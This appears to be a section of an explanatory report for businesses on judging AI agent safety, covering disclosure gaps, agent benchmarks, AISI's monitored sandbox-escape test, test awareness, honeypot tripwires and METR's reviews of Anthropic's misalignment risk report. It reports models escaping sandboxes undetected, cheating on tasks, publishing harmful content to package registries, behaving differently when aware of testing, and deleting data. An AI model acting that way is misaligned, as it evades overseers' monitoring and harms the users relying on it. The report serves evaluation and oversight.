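A business choosing an agent can't judge any of this unless the developer publishes its tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents. According to the summary in *Safety & Alignment*, an online survey of research on agents, 13 of the 30 had the highest level of autonomy, and only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no third-party safety testing.

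Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, and the figures predate most of the models discussed here. Even so, buyers of the other nine highly autonomous agents had no published safety results for the agents themselves. A safety score for the underlying model would not be a substitute, because it would not cover the tools, permissions and instructions that the agents' developers had added.

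### Tests designed for agents

Some tests give an agent a job and track what it does along the way. ST-WebAgentBench, one of several that *Safety & Alignment* lists, checks whether agents follow safety instructions during 222 tasks on websites. On average, agents followed the rules in less than two thirds of the tasks they completed.

AISI's sandbox test counts escapes that a monitor misses. The newest model tested, code-named Derwent, escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 32% of the attempts it carried out, 凤凰网 reports. That rate is lower than Mythos 5.2's but higher than earlier models'. AISI did not disclose who developed Derwent.

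Failure rates per run are more useful than rates per reply for judging unattended work, but even a low rate per run makes a failure likely over many runs. If an agent cheated in 1% of runs and the runs were independent, 100 runs would have about a 63% chance of including at least one case of cheating (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

An average can also hide clustering. In a test that ran 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a cheating rate of only 4%. A business whose work resembled that scenario would see a much higher rate, so it should look at the results for each scenario.

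Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 also covers behaviour that a chat test would miss. Mowshowitz lists sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to public package registries. Mythos 5 had done the last of these in one of Anthropic's incidents.

Test awareness can also distort the results of agent tests. In Anthropic's audits, this awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices more often than those of Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.

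One way to check whether a test still represents real use is to look for the same behaviour in both. The web-design firm could leave a key that opens nothing in a folder its agent reads, and have the harness alert someone if the agent tries to use it. The agent would be doing ordinary work on a real booking form, so it would have little reason to suspect a test. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. If agents triggered such tripwires in live work much more often than they used outside credentials in comparable tests, the test scores would no longer be a good guide to real use.

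### What a low-risk rating depends on

Developers combine test results with other evidence to decide how risky a model is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that its alignment tests and experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment very unlikely. It also relied on monitoring, sandboxes and other safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm. In the worst case, where a model had hidden misalignment across all situations, Anthropic judged the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also listed as a limitation that test awareness could be more common than it believed.

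In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

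The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. With more access, the reviewers might have found better evidence for the safeguards or more problems with them.

A low risk rating can go out of date quickly if it rests mainly on a model's limited capability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also accepted a low rating for Claude Opus 4 partly because that model could not do very much. Models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase them roughly tenfold in a year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research had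 been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk.

As models become more capable, the argument that they are safe will have to rely more on tests and safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment tests. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low, but describes decisions about whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold as "a function of vibes".

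A low rating for catastrophic risk is also of limited use to the hotel owner. The rating isn't meant to cover smaller harms, and a model with a low rating can still delete a year's bookings overnight.
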